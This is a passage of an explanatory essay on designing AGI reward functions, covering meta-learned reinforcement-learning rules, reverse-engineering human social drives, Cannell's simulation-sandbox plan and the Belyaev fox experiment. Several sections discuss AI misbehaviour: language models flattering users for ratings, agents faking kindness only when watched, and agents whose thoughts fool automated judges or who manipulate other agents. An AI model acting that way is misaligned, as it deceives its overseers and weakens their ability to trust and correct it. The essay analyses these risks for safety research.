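In 2021, Byrnes wrote that people had directly invented every learning algorithm his readers had ever heard of. He thought meta-learning, in which a program learns how to learn, only adjusted the settings of human-designed algorithms, and he wrote that any exceptions had not led to state-of-the-art results. He gave the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, whose complicated learning algorithm was entirely human-written except perhaps for some numbers. He conceded that training had given GPT-3 a way of learning that nobody had programmed, but he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

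Four years later, DeepMind researchers published a clear exception in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the equations that determine how an agent changes after a reward. The DeepMind researchers let a neural network, called the meta-network, determine those changes instead.

The agent in their system outputs a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action, and two lists of predictions, $y$ and $z$. Nobody tells the agent what these should predict. The meta-network reads a short stretch of the agent's life, including its outputs and rewards, and produces a target for each output, marked here with a hat. The agent then changes its own parameters to reduce this quantity:

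$$L = D(\hat{\pi}, \pi) + D(\hat{y}, y) + D(\hat{z}, z) + L_{\text{aux}}$$

$D$ measures how far an output is from its target, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ covers some extra predictions that people did define, such as the value of each action. The meta-network starts out random, so its first targets are useless. Over many agents and games, meta-gradients like those that Zheng and colleagues used to learn rewards gradually improve the meta-network until it produces good targets. The researchers can then freeze it and use it to train new agents.

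The first finished rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. Disco103 came from 103 environments and took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives Disco57's average Atari score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, as 13.86, where 1 usually means human-level play. That score was higher than those of all published hand-designed rules. Disco57 also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. Disco103 reached human level in Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero's results in the puzzle game Sokoban.

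The rule also gave the unlabelled predictions a use. They often spiked shortly before a large reward and carried information about how undecided the agent would be later. This suggests that the search found something the standard algorithms lack.

Smaller agents benefit less from Disco103. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, on six human-designed tasks. DQN scored higher on four, including Breakout (9.2 to 1.6), while Disco103 scored higher on Seaquest and Qbert (874 to 409 on Qbert). Gaspard's agents had simple networks and 4 million steps to learn, whereas DeepMind had tested its rule with large networks and 200 million steps. The comparison therefore suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on the agent using it, but doesn't refute DeepMind's results.

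Gaspard also ran a much smaller search, using sixteen games whose rules came from random neural networks. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents trained with its untrained version on all 26 games he tried, but DQN beat them on all six human-designed tasks. He ran the search only once, with less than a hundredth of the experience that Disco57 needed, so a larger search might do better. The games may also have been too simple. Each lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, so agents may seldom have had to plan far ahead.

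Byrnes does not appear to have replied to Oh and colleagues directly. His March 2026 revision of the series still said that the learning algorithm in a typical reinforcement-learning paper contains at most a few hundred bits from a search. That may still be true of a typical paper, but not of a rule stored in a neural network's weights. He had also predicted that a black box combining a learning algorithm and a reward function would run many orders of magnitude slower than human-written code. Disco57 reportedly reached good results on Atari in less time than MuZero, although it is only a learning rule inside a program that people designed.

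His forecast gets some support from Lehman (2025), who reviewed the work for *Nature*. Lehman points out that people designed the space of possible rules, and that finding a radically different kind of reinforcement learning would take new human insights to expand that space. Even so, he thinks people will probably not design future reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Lehman also points out that current meta-learning takes the reward as given, and nobody knows how to design robust reward functions for complicated real-world tasks. His example is language models that flatter users to get good ratings. This problem matters more for social drives, because Oh and colleagues could use the points in each game as a score, but a search for compassion has no such score. Their agents also had short lifetimes. The longest was 200 million steps, which is less than eight months at ten steps per second,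 Byrnes's rough figure for the pace of human thought.

Language models make the forecast harder to test. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) recommends using them to help find new algorithms, and Lehman thinks most researchers now favour that approach. Byrnes contrasts blind search with research, in which someone runs small experiments and puzzles over the results. He partly accepts that a language model could do the puzzling. If it did, he could count its discoveries as research even though no person had designed the algorithm, so his forecast could come true without anyone understanding the result.

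### Editing a drive

Programmers who understand a drive can change it. For example, Byrnes imagines turning jealousy down to zero and compassion up beyond the human range. If a search produced the reward function, programmers would first have to find out what each part does.

In Byrnes's own theory, compassion and spite share a circuit, which makes such edits harder than if each drive had its own. Removing spite could also leave an AGI unwilling to defend norms.

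People could also study a reward function after a search has found it. One of Byrnes's readers proposed evolving a caring drive and then using interpretability tools to understand it. This is reasonable, since reverse-engineering the brain also means studying something that evolved. Software is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record every number in it and repeat any experiment exactly. When another reader objected that evolution did not design the brain to be interpretable, Byrnes replied that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had not designed his networks to be interpretable either. Byrnes did not know which would be easier to understand.

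Editing a drive depends on understanding it, and people could gain that understanding by either route. A small reward network found by search might even be easier to edit than a circuit that neuroscientists only partly understand.

Editing can also make an AGI worse. Byrnes expects that in a world with many AGIs, competition would pressure developers to replace generous AGIs with selfish, ruthlessly competitive ones. A clearly labelled setting for compassion would make that easy.

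### The human record

Human drives have a long track record of producing mostly decent behaviour. Byrnes notes that there is no natural example of a controlled AGI, and he is more optimistic about the social-instinct approach. The best evidence for social drives found by outer-loop search is still the cooperation seen in Wang and colleagues' two simple games.

In February 2026, Byrnes also worried that every reward function in the search space might produce a callous AGI, in which case running the search longer would not help. He thinks this could easily happen because he expects a safe AGI to need a highly unorthodox reward function. Programmers who start with a good theory of human drives at least have a reason to believe that their search space contains a decent reward function.

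But people with ordinary human drives have also kept slaves and committed genocide. A reader warned Byrnes that re-running evolution would bring "the good with the bad", and copying its result would do the same. Byrnes agreed that almost nobody has consistent morals. He thinks people share social instincts, but that these do not form a consistent moral framework.

He would deal with cruelty by editing the drives that cause it, but every edit makes the record of human behavior less relevant. An AGI that felt no jealousy or spite, and more compassion than any person ever has, would be a new kind of mind. Small changes are safer in this respect because people already vary. For example, researchers could study how people who are hardly ever jealous behave.

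The record also contains little evidence of how people would treat beings far weaker than themselves. Another reader pointed out that no human is kind to microorganisms, and worried that an AGI with human instincts would feel the same about people. Byrnes doubts that kindness depends on similarity, since dogs can be nice to humans and goats. That is some evidence that kindness can cross species, but a superintelligence might outclass a person by far more than a dog outclasses a goat.

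Even an AGI that started out kind could change as it learned. Byrnes compares it to a newly elected president who wants to stay honest. She can give an accountant access to her bank records and meet regularly with a sensible friend, but she cannot guarantee what she will want after years in power. Copying human drives would not remove this risk, since many human leaders have changed for the worse.

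Byrnes suggests one reason to prefer human drives to invented ones that applies even if the AGI behaves badly. If an AGI did wipe out humanity, he thinks it might be better if the mind left behind had something like human values. He admits he has not thought about this much, and the argument offers little reassurance to people whose main concern is human survival.

### Starting before the AGI exists

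Neuroscientists can study drives now, whereas a full-scale search needs a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has written. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes calls reverse-engineering social instincts "particularly impactful and tractable" and offers to tell interested laboratories about funding. He has since developed his theory of compassion and approval, which he considers progress, though nobody has yet found the central parts of the circuit.

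He also thinks the subject is neglected. He has the impression that neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards and practically none that directly address what its reward function is. A laboratory that studies learning needs only one reward and one punishment, such as cheese and electric shocks. The parts of the reward function that make people care about each other are much harder to study, but few people have tried, so there may be easy discoveries left.

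If researchers wait for the learning algorithm, they may not have time to search. Byrnes thinks training a brain-like AGI could plausibly take only weeks or months. If it took one month, a search of ten generations would take ten months, while a competitor with the same algorithm could train one agent with a careless reward function in one month.

The search would also create many capable agents whose motives nobody knew. Each would need a secure environment, and Byrnes lists building one as an open problem. He also expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious, even if their designers try to prevent it. If he is right, a search over 100,000 lifetimes would create 100,000 conscious beings, many with drives that made them miserable. Reverse-engineering harms laboratory mice, but experiments on them don't require anyone to raise a possible superintelligence.

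However, people can already search on a small scale. Wang and colleagues did so years ago, and the two forum members who are simulating instincts in a toy world need only modest computers. Testing whether the results work in a learner as capable as a person has to wait, but copied drives will need the same test.

Neuroscience may also be too slow. Mapping a fruit fly's wiring took about ten years, and Byrnes thinks AGI could arrive in five. By then, neuroscientists would probably have a few well-understood circuits from mice and an untested theory about people. The small field around Byrnes has a budget of less than $1.5 million a year, so it can't do much to speed this up.

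Starting early is more valuable if partial results are useful. Programmers could realize from a rough theory of the desire for approval that an AGI rewarded for receiving praise may learn to fake virtue, even if nobody has found the neurons that produce the desire. But a partly reverse-engineered circuit can't replace a working drive, and the missing part could be what prevents cruelty.

### Who else could use the results

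Publishing the brain's learning algorithm would help every developer who wanted to build a brain-like AGI, including reckless ones. A description of the circuits for guilt would be of little use to anyone without a learner to install them in. People who worry about AGI can therefore study the Steering Subsystem with less fear of speeding up AGI development. This fits Byrnes's claim that an agent can be brilliant without compassion. It also helps that researchers can study the reward function more or less separately from the learning algorithm.

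The separation isn't complete, because some drives make an agent more capable. A drive for novelty made Singh and colleagues' simulated bird far better at finding food, with no change to its learning algorithm. A detailed account of how the brainstem produces curiosity could therefore help developers build AGI sooner.

Marblestone's ideas suggest this effect could be large. In his essay for Asterisk, he recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution built many highly specific cost functions into the brain. These functions score errors in learning, and would train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. If he is right, some of the brain's ability to learn quickly comes from the signals that steer it. In Byrnes's theory, the Steering Subsystem also directs attention and switches learning on and off, which could interest someone who only wanted a faster learner.

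A search for drives carries a similar risk. If its fitness function rewards success at difficult tasks, the search will find drives that make agents more capable. It also needs an efficient learner before it can start. The rule DeepMind discovered was an advance in capability from the start, and its developers released the finished version, Disco103, for anyone to use.

Researchers can limit the risk by choosing what to study. The circuits for sympathy are probably less useful to a developer in a hurry than the circuits for curiosity. Mapping a whole brain rules out this choice because the map includes the cortex. Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem would cost less and reveal less about the learning algorithm, but it would omit the connections that, in Byrnes's theory, carry learned thoughts about other people to the social drives.

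## What search could still contribute

Byrnes thinks outer-loop search could still set the strengths of the drives even if people write the reward function themselves. Neuroscientists might discover exactly how the brain computes sympathy and still not know how heavily to weight a machine's sympathy against its curiosity. Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the best way to choose a number is sometimes to run the program with many different values. Measuring a drive's strength in the brain wouldn't remove the need for this, because a strength that suits a person may not suit a machine that has no body and thinks much faster.

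Such a search needs far fewer lifetimes than a search for a whole reward function, and it can help people understand drives before anyone installs them in an AGI.

### Removing drives and filling gaps

Byrnes suspects that a sense of fairness may depend on jealousy. Nobody can test this by removing jealousy from a child, but programmers could delete it from a simulated agent's reward function, retrain the agent from scratch and see whether it still shares fairly. If fairness disappeared every time, Byrnes would have to reconsider his plan to weaken jealousy.

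Deleting one drive at a time can mislead. If sympathy and the wish for approval are each enough to make an agent help, the agent will still help after either one is deleted, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. A thorough test of seven drives has to try all 128 combinations, with several lifetimes for each. Timing also matters, because an agent might need attachment to develop well but not to keep behaving well as an adult. Deleting the drive before training could therefore give a different result from deleting it in an adult.

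Search could also suggest ways to fill the gaps that neuroscience leaves. In Byrnes's formula for compassion and spite, $f$ measures how much someone seems like a friend, but he has not worked out how the brain calculates it. He gives examples of the kinds of algorithm to look for in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, but does not claim that they are complete or accurate. A program could generate short candidate algorithms for $f$. One might average how well things have gone when the person was around, and another might give betrayals twice the weight of favours. Programmers would run agents with each candidate and compare their friendships with human ones, for instance by counting how many favours it takes to make up for a betrayal.

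The winning candidate would be a hypothesis for neuroscientists to test, because a term can work in a simulation merely by compensating for a weak learner. Jane Wang, who led the Cleanup and Harvest experiments, expects AGI to become interwoven with society. In the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 083 Jane Wang*, she says people will need to understand what induces cooperation. A search that produced a readable formula would help with this even if nobody put the formula into a machine.

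### Fitting drives to recorded behaviour

Researchers can also search for the reward function that best explains what animals or people actually did. The score is then the match to the data:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \text{situation}_t, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the unknown strengths of the drives, and the search picks the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If someone pays 1 unit to give a stranger 3 but refuses to pay 1 to give 2, the weight on the stranger's payoff is probably between 1/3 and 1/2. Many such choices narrow the range.

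The economists Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk did this with more than 150 students in Zurich, in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019). The students repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In some games, the partner had first treated them kindly or unkindly. The researchers estimated how much weight students gave to the partner's payoff, letting it vary with the partner's earlier behaviour and with whether the student was getting more or less than the partner.

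The students fell into three types. Roughly 40% were strongly altruistic, half were moderately altruistic, and about a tenth would pay to reduce the payoff of a partner who was ahead of them. There was no purely selfish type. The types were stable when the students returned three months later, and fitting each student separately predicted new choices only slightly better than the three types did. A few numbers therefore captured most of the differences between these people, at least in games about money.

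Those numbers describe what adults value after years of learning, so a programmer could not just copy them into a reward function. To fit innate drives, a search would have to raise an agent with each candidate reward function and compare the resulting adult with real people. The games also do not distinguish sympathy from a wish to look generous to the experimenter. A perfect match to human behaviour would also reproduce the behaviour of the tenth of people who pay to make others worse off.

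Models would be easier to fit to animals in some respects, since researchers control the animals' upbringing. Liu and colleagues' experiments on lonely mice did not show how much discomfort a mouse would put up with for company. Researchers could isolate mice for different periods, let them choose whether to cross an unpleasantly bright or cold area to reach a sister, and fit the missing constants to their choices.

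### A reward function with two unknown numbers

Suppose programmers accept Byrnes's account of sympathy and approval and write this reward function:

$$\text{reward} = \text{own payoff} + s \times \text{sympathy} + a \times \text{approval}$$

The sympathy term is the change in how another person feels, and the approval term is how pleased people are with the agent. Both terms come from neuroscience, and the search has to find $s$ and $a$.

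The programmers test four situations. In the first, the agent loses 1 unit by helping and improves someone's feelings by 3, but nobody will know who helped. In the second, the agent loses 1 unit by helping and improves the person's feelings by only half a unit. In the third, the agent could give a friend a drug she doesn't want, which would add 4 units to her pleasure but bring 3 units of disapproval. In the fourth, a flattering lie would win 1 unit of approval but leave the friend 2 units worse off.

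| Situation | Reward for acting | What the agent should do | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help unseen | −1 + 3*s* | Act | *s* > 1/3 |
| Make a wasteful sacrifice | −1 + 0.5*s* | Refuse | *s* < 2 |
| Drug a friend | 4*s* − 3*a* | Refuse | *a* > 1.33*s* |
| Tell a flattering lie | *a* − 2*s* | Refuse | *a* < 2*s* |

An agent with sympathy $s$ = 0.6 and approval $a$ = 1 behaves well in all four cases. Without the approval drive, it drugs its friend. Without the sympathy drive, it tells the lie and doesn't help when no one is watching, so this agent needs both drives.

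The search needs a fitness function, and the obvious ones fail. If the fitness function were the agent's own reward, the search could raise the score just by making $s$ and $a$ larger. If it were other people's pleasure, the search would favour agents that drug people, and if it were their approval, it would favour agents that lie. The programmers do better to count how often the agent does what the third column of the table requires, but they have to fill in that column themselves.

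The choice of training situations matters just as much. Suppose the training world contains only public helping, which carries a penalty of 1, improves someone's feelings by 3 and earns 2 units of approval. The reward for helping is −1 + 3$s$ + 2$a$, so an agent with no sympathy ($s$ = 0) and an $a$ of 0.6 helps every time and gets a perfect score, but stops helping when nobody is watching. To catch this, the programmers have to keep some worlds out of the search and use them only for the final check. If they adjust the numbers after a failure, they need new worlds for the next check, because the old ones have become part of the training.

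Suppose they train on all four situations in the table, choose $s$ = 0.6 and $a$ = 1, and then test the agent on a more tempting lie that was not in training, which wins 2 units of approval and harms the friend by 3. The agent gets 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 for telling it, so it lies. Lowering $a$ to 0.85 makes it refuse. But if another lie wins 2 and harms the friend by 2, the agent refuses only when $a$ is less than $s$, and it refuses to drug its friend only when $a$ is more than 1.33$s$, so no pair of values satisfies both conditions.

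In that case, the search fails however many lifetimes it runs, because the reward function has the wrong form. The programmers could change the approval term to count only approval the friend would still give after learning the truth. They would then have to work out how the agent could calculate this, and ask neuroscientists whether the human brain does anything similar.

The programmers would also have to repeat the search with larger learners. A small learner might not connect a lie with the harm it causes weeks later, so it would lie at any positive value of $a$. If the programmers then set $a$ close to zero, a larger learner with the same settings would drug its friends. If the acceptable values keep changing as the learner grows, the programmers have no basis for choosing values for an AGI.

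Evolution can provide another check by showing whether a design survives among rivals. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests a human-designed agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, in an evolutionary competition. The agent has a theory of mind, meaning it reasons about why other agents behave as they do. It beat existing strategies based on simple automata and sustained cooperation under a wider range of conditions, including more kinds of noise. Programmers could likewise place their sympathetic agents among exploiters. If the agents died out, that would be a warning that people may come under pressure to replace them, though survival would not prove that they were kind.

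### Cannell's case for a larger role

Jake Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, would use selection for much more than two numbers. He set out his plan in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), or "LOVE in a simbox" for short. A simbox is a closed simulation in which brain-like agents grow up together. In *Blog post review* (2022), Bayesian Investor calls the post very interesting but suspects that many readers gave up before reaching its best parts.

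Cannell also wants to copy mechanisms from the brain. Like Byrnes, he thinks that crude innate detectors help the brain locate its learned concepts of other people. An agent could use the same method to find its concept of what others want and make that its goal. It could aim at people's "empowerment", their ability to achieve whatever goals they have, so it would not need a detailed model of human values. Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) as proof that the basic idea works in simple environments, but says their version may not scale to large ones.

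The agent begins by seeking empowerment for itself, since that drives it to learn. Later, concern for others has to take over. If this happens too early, the agent may learn too little, and if it happens too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish. Cannell considers getting this timing right the central difficulty, and he would test many designs to find it.

Panels of people would watch the agents in situations where their choices affect others and score them for altruism. Narrow AI systems would learn to predict those scores so the judging could keep up with larger simulations. The judges would rate designs more than individual agents and would expect scores to vary during childhood, since altruistic adults may once have been selfish children.

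The most promising designs would face a final test in a world where magic replaces technology. One agent would gain enough power to choose between ruling the world at everyone else's expense and giving up its life to resurrect and empower them all. The other agents, living and dead, could then inspect the worlds left by different winners and choose which one to live in. Their choices would be a second measure of how well each winner had treated them.

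Cannell says he is "certainly not using some blind genetic evolutionary process". People would start from the brain's best designs and improve them between rounds, so his plan is also a hybrid. He thinks the plan would add little to the cost of AGI, because developers train many versions anyway and would need only one more run outside the simulation. He would also archive agents that might have moral worth so people could revive them later.

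### What the farm foxes show

The best-known evidence that selection can change social behaviour quickly comes from an experiment begun in 1959 by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred silver foxes for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, described its first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females. Experimenters offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, repeating the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. They bred from at most 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people.

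By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. These "elite" pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population by 1999. The experimenters did not need to understand the fox brain to achieve this. Hare and colleagues (2005) also found that tame fox pups followed human pointing as well as dog puppies did, although nobody had selected them for it.

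The speed at which the foxes became tame is less impressive because Belyaev did not begin with wild animals. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord and colleagues traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, sometimes for friendliness. Spotted coats and other features that people often credit to Belyaev's selection had existed there decades earlier. The paper mainly criticizes the theory that tameness brings a package of physical changes with it, and Trut's figures for tameness still stand.

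Trut also reports that after a dozen generations, the tame foxes' stress hormone levels were little more than half those of ordinary farm foxes. Much of the change may therefore have come from weakening a fear that foxes already had. That is more like the adjustment of drive strengths that Byrnes expects than like the discovery of a new drive. A fox that licks someone's hand evidently likes people, but the breeders never tested whether it would give up anything for them.

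### Selecting for appearances

The foxes had no reason to fake tameness, but a more intelligent agent may have good reasons to fake kindness, and a search that scores only behaviour would still select that agent. Cannell's main reply is that his agents won't know anyone is judging them. They grow up in a historical or fantasy world without the concepts to suspect a simulation, and they never see their scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. He would also design their religions to leave out gods who reward altruism, since an agent that expected divine judgement might behave well for that reason alone. He admits that this could be difficult, because human societies have often come to believe in such gods.

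Secrecy removes one reason for faking, but agents that live together still gain from a good reputation with each other. Selection can also favour a false appearance without any agent intending to deceive, as it did with Ofria's digital organisms.

The judges do have an advantage over the other agents, because they can watch what an agent does when it thinks it is alone. How much this helps depends on how often the tests expose opportunists, which are kind only when it benefits them. Suppose 5% of designs produce kind agents, 45% produce opportunists, and the rest produce openly selfish agents, which the judges reject at once. Of the remaining designs, 10% produce kind agents. If each test exposes an opportunist one time in ten, that share rises to 24% among designs that survive ten tests and 96% among those that survive fifty. But if the tests never create a situation in which an opportunist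 would act differently from a kind agent, the share stays at 10% however many tests the judges run.

Cannell's final test is meant to create that situation, because an agent with complete power no longer needs a good reputation. Judges could also read the agents' thoughts, since Cannell expects brain-like agents to have an inner monologue that people would have tools to search. Byrnes is much less hopeful about reading thoughts. At perhaps ten thoughts a second, a 30-year life contains about ten billion, many built from concepts the agent invented. Automated judges could keep up, but selection would then favour any agent whose thoughts looked better to those judges than they really were.

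The judges also have to know what they are looking for. Cannell replies that socially skilled people already judge each other's motives well, and that the goal is only to match the most altruistic humans. This fairly answers the demand for a complete theory of goodness, since the fox breeders could recognise tameness without a theory of it. But people learned this skill by dealing with other people, and a new kind of mind could show the same signs for different reasons. Asking the other agents to judge doesn't fully solve this, because a winner could have manipulated them into adoring it.

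A design could pass every test and still turn out badly in the final run, outside the simulation. Cannell argues that a mind depends above all on the data it learns from. In the final run, the agent would grow up with modern technology, real people and probably the knowledge that it is an AI, none of which its predecessors had when the judges chose the design.
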